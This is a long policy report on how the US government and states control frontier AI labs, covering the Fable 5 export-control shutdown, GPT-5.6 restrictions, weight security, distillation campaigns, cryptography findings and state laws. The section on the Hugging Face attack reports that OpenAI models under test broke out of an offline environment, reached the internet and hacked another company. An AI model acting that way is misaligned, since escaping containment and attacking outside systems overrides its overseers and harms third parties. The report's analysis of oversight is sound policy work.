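The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, almost 19 days after it became unavailable. S&P Global later described the reversal as partial, which fits the June 26 letter better than the June 30 one. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). No federal law requires a lab to get approval before releasing a model to Americans.

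In return for lifting the controls, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The company's own post sets out what it would do in more detail:

- give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and help from Anthropic's staff;
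- tell officials quickly about significant bypasses or patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports with them before publication;
- create teams to work on government priorities and set aside a "significant" amount of compute for government testing and research;
- help write a voluntary security standard for all frontier labs.

Some of this continued work Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

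Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. In June, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, predicted that Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its main product at short notice. The S-1 that Anthropic published in October listed government action among its risks. FutureSearch also lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from 88 to 78 percent. Anthropic went public in November, so the episode seems to have done little lasting damage to its ability to raise money.

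### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to restrict the launch. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI released the model on June 26 to around 20 companies. It had expected to stagger the launch but not to need approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It also objected that such a process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, and said it should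 not become the long-term default.

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. No letter compelled OpenAI to agree, but it did so two weeks after watching a competitor lose its best models overnight. According to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, the Commerce Department approved the wider release after more testing. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI scheduled the public launch for July 9.

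| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public | Small group of partners | Unreleased |
| June 12 (night) | Off for everyone | Off for everyone | Unreleased |
| June 26 | Off for everyone | More than 100 approved US institutions | About 20 approved companies |
| July 1 | Public | Selected organizations | Limited preview |
| July 9 | Public | Selected organizations | Public |

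BIS has not followed its letters with a general rule on models. Its November 2026 rule covers remote access to what it calls "chips and servers". Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS instead identify the technical features that worried it and publish a temporary control on every model that had them. Without such a rule, labs have to use what happened to Anthropic to guess what BIS might restrict. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary path.

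### How well the government could see, stop and direct

The letter stopped both models in less than five hours, without police, a court order or access to any servers. It worked because Anthropic's executives and assets are in the United States and the company chose to comply. The government meant to restrict foreigners but could not limit the effect to them. American businesses also lost access, including some that were using Mythos 5 to defend their networks.

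The restriction was this blunt partly because it was rushed. The June 26 arrangement shows that Anthropic could serve vetted institutions once both sides had a list, so a few days' notice might have spared many American organizations the shutdown. Notice would have helped ordinary users of Fable 5 less, because checking the citizenship of millions of people would take much longer and many would refuse to send Anthropic their passports.

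The outage was also a mild test of how much customers depend on these models. If the hospital in Munich had been using Fable 5, it would have lost the model at about 4 a.m. on a Saturday and could have switched to an older Claude model before the doctors arrived. Few organizations could have rebuilt their work around a model in three days. The same letter would do far more harm if it came a year after a model's release or covered all of Anthropic's models.

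The government's ability to monitor the model was weaker. Its testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet it learned of the bypass from Amazon. Amazon had good reasons to report a security problem, but it also sells competing AI services, so the government was relying on a company with its own interests. The settlement gives officials earlier access to models and quicker reports of misuse. Before the dispute, Anthropic had also decided to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses. This may matter too, because prosecutors with a warrant could demand the stored conversations.

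The government could not directly order Anthropic to build a better classifier or lend the government compute. It got both by stopping the models and then negotiating over their return. This probably succeeded where the Pentagon had failed because the Commerce Department took away Anthropic's best products everywhere, while the Pentagon could take away only one customer. The Commerce Department also asked for things Anthropic mostly supported already, whereas the Pentagon wanted it to give up limits it considered essential, which probably mattered too. It is still unknown whether a shutdown could force a lab to do something it strongly opposed. The longer the lab refused, the more the shutdown would hurt American customers as well as the lab.

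### Did customers switch to Chinese models?

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the episode pushed users toward Chinese open-weight models. They note that the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders, and that a Japanese lab promoted its own model as safe from export controls. They call these announcements responses to American policy. That may be true of the advertising, but a frontier model takes months to develop, so Z.ai can't have made GLM-5.2 in response to a letter sent the evening before.

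Graylin and Rosenwasser take their usage figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth came before June 12, and low prices could explain it without any loss of trust. The two percentages also may not measure quite the same thing. Weekly figures for customers outside the United States, before and after the shutdown, would be a much better test, but Graylin and Rosenwasser don't provide them.

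There is no sign in Anthropic's sales that customers left in large numbers. Its annualized revenue averaged about $33 billion in the first half of 2026 and had reached about $81 billion by October. But these totals don't separate foreign customers from American ones, and a slower shift away from Anthropic could be missing from them. For example, if a company keeps using Claude but installs a Chinese lab's open-weight model as a backup, the lab earns nothing from it and Anthropic loses no revenue until the next shutdown.

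## How can a host country protect frontier AI from theft and misuse?

The June letter could cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 because the model ran only on computers where Anthropic could switch it off. A thief with a copy of the weights could have kept running the model without its safeguards, despite any order from Washington. Theft therefore reduces both a host country's control over a model and its lead in AI.

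Besides model weights, labs need to protect their training methods, which would help a rival build better models, and unreleased models stronger than anything they sell. In 2026, those unreleased models began to make discoveries that are dangerous in themselves, such as flaws in the mathematics behind encryption. The people trying to steal these secrets range from ordinary criminals to competitors and foreign intelligence services. They target American companies mainly because those companies have the best models. A Chinese lab six months behind OpenAI would gain far more from OpenAI's secrets than OpenAI would from the Chinese lab's.

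### How secure are the weights?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, provides the usual terms for describing the security of model weights. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
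| SL3 | Organized cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarizes a study that identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. Irregular's chief executive co-authored the study. Any one of these attacks could be enough to steal a lab's weights, even if the lab blocked all the others.

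In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker notes that no lab says publicly which security level it has reached, and that labs sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls for its Claude Opus 4 model. It designed them mainly against criminals and other attackers without a state's resources, and did not aim to stop the most sophisticated state operations.

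One of those controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte. Someone could copy it out over a connection of 10 gigabits a second in under 15 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, copying it would take more than nine days, which gives the lab time to notice. The slower connection could still carry about 300,000 tokens of answers every second.

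Some US intelligence officials fear China could steal AI labs' work on encryption, and the labs handle their own security, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources, so defenses that keep out a criminal gang today may fail against the same gang later.

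Nevo proposed a national effort to reach SL5. There is a good economic argument for involving the government, because strict security slows a lab's researchers, so a rival that skips it may release first, and because much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the lab. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for data centers, appeared in 2026, but no law requires labs to meet it.

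The government has offered help instead. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies may share intelligence about attackers, test defenses with the labs, help protect data centers and vet staff, and support security research that companies can't undertake alone. Most of the memorandum is about getting frontier models to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. It orders baseline security practices for the government's own national security systems but sets no minimum for the labs.

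The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, for reasons such as sharing threat intelligence. Without these exceptions, the policy could have cut the government off from a lab it wanted to protect, given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

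### Secrets in people's heads

Training methods are harder to protect than weights because a lab can keep weights in a few guarded places, but not what its engineers know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level approach to this knowledge and identifies 44 kinds of attack. An engineer can pass on some insights in a brief conversation, so any serious plan to protect them has to cover the people who work at the labs.

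Many of those people come from abroad. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a Georgetown University research center cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The labs don't publish figures for their staff, but Lawfare found that most of OpenAI's nine original researchers appear to have been immigrants. A ban on foreign staff would affect a smaller share than 70 percent, because export law doesn't count citizens, permanent residents or protected refugees as foreign persons.

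Before June 2026, administration officials suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models. The Information reported that industry objections kept the idea out of that month's executive order. But the June 12 letter then temporarily shut out Anthropic's foreign employees.

A ban on foreign employees would be quick to impose and would not require judging people individually. It would also address a real risk, since foreign governments can threaten employees' relatives at home. But it would push out people who already know the methods it is supposed to protect, and some of them would take jobs with competitors abroad. The ban would still leave the risk from American employees, such as those whose gambling debts make them easier to bribe.

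*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, whose authors include Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute, a former State Department lawyer, sets out an alternative. Arms makers and chip companies have employed foreigners for decades under technology control plans, written procedures that determine who may see controlled information. Khawam and the other authors want labs to adopt such plans and to match each check to the damage the employee could do:

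- most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government blacklists;
- those who use unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would face a review of their travel, contacts and financial ties to certain countries;
- the few who could move weights or switch off safeguards would face something closer to the vetting for a security clearance.

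The lab would also log employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can generate controlled information that was never in any file. Companies in other industries can protect controlled documents by recording who opens them, but such records would not capture information that a model generates.

California law makes counterintelligence investigations harder for AI labs. An employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the inquiry, get the person's written consent and let them request a copy of the report. In a counterintelligence case, that report may reveal what investigators know about a foreign spy service. Under NSPM-11, the government could keep the sensitive material and give the lab only a recommendation. That would help the lab, but an employee who lost access would have little chance to correct a mistake, so a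 published standard ought to include a way to appeal.

Even a careful standard would leave hard cases. Export rules let companies share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries without a license, but this exception doesn't cover Chinese citizens. The separate rules for military technology call for denying licenses to Chinese citizens. A Chinese researcher might therefore have to avoid tests designed to draw out weapons information while continuing other work on the same model.

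Khawam et al. want the government to publish its standard so that labs don't have to infer it from letters to individual companies. This seems right even if one favors strict rules. Researchers can plan a career in the United States if they know which jobs are open to them. Rules that might appear without warning discourage even people the government never meant to exclude.

### Copying a model through its answers

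A competitor can learn from a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers, without stealing its weights or hiring its developer's staff. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of exchanging over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Their questions focused on Claude's strengths, such as writing software and using other programs. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

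Anthropic said it had traced some of the activity to particular researchers, but it published little of the underlying evidence. It also had a stake in the conclusion because it competes with these labs and supports the chip controls that it says distillation undermines. It later reported more campaigns by seven China-based labs, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

The government took up the accusation in a joint advisory in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

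Ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. But these answers are more useful than their volume suggests, because developers can use them late in training to teach a model that already handles language how to reason or program. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation has roughly halved the American lead, which is a better measure of its effect than the number of tokens. By that estimate distillation is very important, but calling it "core" to labs that also do original research is probably too strong.

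*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The charge of a double standard has some merit. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) points out that one could accuse American labs of training on pirated books, and cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But Kimi is an open-weight model, so Thinking Machines would not have needed thousands of fake accounts to use it.

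Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate filings and official documents, many of which openly describe using American models' answers to train Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. This evidence, which is independent of the labs and the American government, shows that the practice is widespread in China. It is weaker evidence of the secret campaigns that Anthropic described.

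Distillation itself is not illegal, so Washington has no straightforward remedy. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the Commerce Department that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they promised nothing specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table". Either measure could hurt a Chinese lab by cutting off its American suppliers, but the lab's model would keep what it had already learned.

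The labs do most of the daily work of preventing copying. They look for coordinated accounts, share warnings with one another and with cloud companies, and try to make answers less useful for training. They can do little to stop legitimate customers from selling records of their conversations. Competitors will probably always obtain some of the answers that a lab sells to millions of people, so the realistic aim is to make copying slower and more expensive.

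### Choosing the customers

Anthropic had tried to keep Chinese companies out before it made its accusations. In September 2025 it banned customers more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it doesn't serve, including China. The ban would cover a Singaporean firm with a 60 percent Chinese parent, but not one with a 40 percent Chinese shareholder. It kept out Chinese-owned companies that gave their true names, but the fraudulent accounts show that it was much less effective against those that didn't.

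For models with dangerous cyber abilities, labs have gone further and chosen customers one by one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier version of Mythos, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organizations through Project Glasswing. The founding partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, whose software much of the world uses. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the project found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within weeks.

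Limited release gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get a model of similar strength. It probably protects against copying too, since Anthropic said the later distillation campaigns targeted its generally available models. But the best Chinese open-weight models trail by only about half a year in cyber skills, and a small company may take longer than that to repair its systems.

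The method also leaves a private company to decide who gets protection first. Representative Josh Gottheimer complained that about 40 companies had access at first and that non-disclosure agreements kept them from warning others about the flaws they found, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*. Anthropic's action satisfied him, and the project later grew to about 200 organizations, including NATO. Each addition helped another defender but gave the lab one more partner whose security it had to trust. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, lists exclusion among the drawbacks of such gatekeeping, and foreign governments have also been excluded.

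### When a model finds something dangerous

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The weakness cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million (2^26). HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US government's selection process the next day. Disclosing the weakness was an easy choice because HAWK was still a candidate, and the disclosure kept it from becoming a standard.

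The labs also found weaknesses in existing encryption. VandeHei reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the government about unexpectedly fast progress. They believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough compute, though they had not yet done so. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners of national security systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing systems at risk, but it named neither the companies nor the algorithms, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026).

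These discoveries are separate from the papers Anthropic published on November 30 about lattice cryptography, a family of post-quantum methods. Those papers describe a theoretical attack that would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic showed drafts to the government and outside cryptographers before publishing. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes some mathematicians who then complained that weeks of secrecy over a harmless result had caused needless panic.

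The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to be "tightly restricted to a small, dedicated team" in close contact with the agency, as quoted in HeadTopics' *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research*. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the labs agreed. He adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

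In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. The companies announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They plan to finish moving their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027.

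The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use but opposes slowing the research. Mathematical discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few labs, so a pause would leave defenders ignorant of flaws that an adversary might find anyway. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers have long judged whether to trust a system by whether it survives attempts to break it.

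The best argument for a pause is that it would prevent the theft of new results. If the labs can't yet keep out a determined state, each new attack they discover could end up with a foreign intelligence service. Goldwasser's argument deals with independent discovery, not theft. But a pause would help only if China were unlikely to find the same weaknesses soon. If Chinese models trail by about six months in mathematics, as they do in cyber skills, Chinese researchers could catch up around the middle of 2027, before Google's recommended 2029 deadline for moving to post-quantum encryption. Defenders probably gain more from knowing which systems to replace first than they would from a delay of a few months.

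Secrecy about the method is easier to defend, because an organization can replace its encryption without knowing exactly how the old encryption fails, and a published attack would help criminals as well as cryptographers. But the NSA says adversaries are already recording messages, and secrecy can't protect the ones they have. Suppose the hospital in Munich must keep patient records confidential for 30 years and needs three years to change its encryption. A record it sends over the internet just before the change must stay unreadable until 33 years from now, whether or not the labs publish anything.

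Hiding which algorithms are weak did less good, and the secret didn't last. The day after the NSA's warning, Google and Mozilla announced they were moving away from P-256, a widely used encryption standard, which gave outsiders a strong hint about where to look. Organizations without private briefings had to work out their priorities from such hints. The NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it has a reason to leave some weaknesses unrepaired, and foreigners can't check whether that influenced its advice. Independent cryptographers with access to the findings could reduce both problems by confirming which systems need replacing and setting a date for publishing the rest of the findings.

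## Who governs frontier AI companies in the United States?

The federal government switched off Fable 5 in an afternoon, but no federal law specifies how a lab must test a model before release or who may inspect the lab. The rules come from federal requests, the laws of three states, the companies' own charters and the European Union.

### A voluntary federal review

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older agreements. The center had completed more than 40 assessments but had no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). It is also vulnerable to political pressure. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days amid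 reported White House concern about Burns's ties to the company.

President Trump's executive order of June 2 added a second review, run by the security agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the NSA decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which officials help choose.

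Labs can legally decline the review, and the order also rules out using it as the basis for a mandatory license. But another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, so the government can still restrict a lab's model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. The order had told them to design it with AI developers, yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed companies in August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The framework was still secret in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether a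 company took part. Outsiders know that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman mentioned it.

On September 9, 28 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, asked Trump to release the framework. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay secret, but argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and put smaller labs at a disadvantage. A lab could train its model to pass a published test, which is a good reason to keep the cyber tests classified, but not a reason to withhold the procedure, such as how long officials have to decide and how a lab can challenge the decision.

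### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
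- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

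The companies set deadlines later, at a meeting on December 3. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the January date. The auditors may start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. Trump also announced a separate federal task force on October 4 and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due at about the same time as the standards.

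A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If a company falsely told customers or investors that it had an independent auditor, the Federal Trade Commission or the investors could accuse it of deception. But a company could easily hire an independent auditor and learn little from the audit, and its statement would still be true.

### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed the only American laws written specifically for frontier labs. The three laws are similar, and all apply to developers of the largest models.

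| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Main state body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
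| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. If a lab wrote its White House Accord promises into its framework, breaking them would violate California law.

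Companies still write the standards that states hold them to. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that even the Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own frameworks. This lets the rules keep up with the technology, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's financial regulator can get around this problem by writing further rules.

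The fines are tiny for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million, according to BillTrack50, and in October Anthropic made that much in sales in less than seven minutes. New York can fine companies up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

The reporting duties probably matter more. Large developers must send California's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so the public learns little from them, but the office has a legal right to information about unreleased models that companies currently give federal agencies voluntarily.

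### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing tests broke out of an offline environment, connected to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. California's new law did not cover the attack because of how it defines a reportable incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill by Wiener in 2024.

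California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older laws instead. He subpoenaed OpenAI in late September as part of an investigation of several incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued on November 16. It alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair business practices by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards.

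If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which would be more direct control over a lab than anything in the new state laws. The outcome is hard to predict because American courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends beyond the polluted rivers and blocked roads it originally covered. California also depends financially on the industry OpenAI belongs to. Companies in the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

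### Can Washington override the states?

A federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, but a president can't repeal state laws by executive order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as invalid where they conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute.

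Federal opposition to state AI laws has had some effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican's AI bill similar to California's law cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

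The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the three state laws. After Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, so Illinois could keep its audits even if Congress required none. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author has not agreed. They count 56 Democratic senators and at least 259 Democratic representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in a full House, so neither version is likely to pass without Republican votes.

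Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that states may define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also quotes Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objecting to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Schruers's argument is persuasive for AI law in general but less so for frontier labs, because the three laws closely resemble one another and place their main duties on very large companies. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a lab would probably follow the strictest of the three laws everywhere.

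### Why Delaware has a say over OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce this on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because it was incorporated there, and California's because it operated from San Francisco, so OpenAI needed to satisfy both before it could restructure. In May 2025, after talks with them, it dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Both attorneys general accepted a revised plan that October, with conditions.

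On safety and security questions, the directors of OpenAI's business must now consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. The committee's chair may observe the business's board meetings but can't belong to that board. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of major changes to its governance. The attorneys general could go to court if OpenAI broke these terms, but nobody can do so simply because a company ignores the White House Accord.

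This hold comes from OpenAI's charitable past, so it doesn't extend to the other labs. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation and was never a charity. Its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company those suing must together own at least $2 million of stock. Companies can also reincorporate in another state, as xAI's owner, SpaceX, did when it moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

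### What boards, trusts and evaluators can block

Anthropic's founders and Mark Zuckerberg hold votes that protect them from other shareholders, but not from regulators, suppliers or the resignation of key engineers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and that majority could dismiss the chief executive or hold back a model. But the trust itself has no vote on releases, and changing the board could take longer than releasing a model.

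A board's legal control of an AI company may give it little power in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then had full legal control, dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered to hire the staff, and almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. A board that wanted to stop a release would probably need the support of its engineers or a regulator.

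Outside evaluators can see a great deal but can't block anything. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. If METR found a serious danger, someone else would have to act on the report. California's law protects employees from retaliation if they report a danger, but they also depend on someone else to act.

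### Rules from Brussels

The European Union can regulate American labs because they sell in Europe. Its AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The developer has to document the model, summarize its training data and adopt a copyright policy. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that sets out how to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

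The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, have experts test a model, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2.4 billion for Anthropic at its October rate of sales. No American agency has a standing power to require testing of a lab's model.

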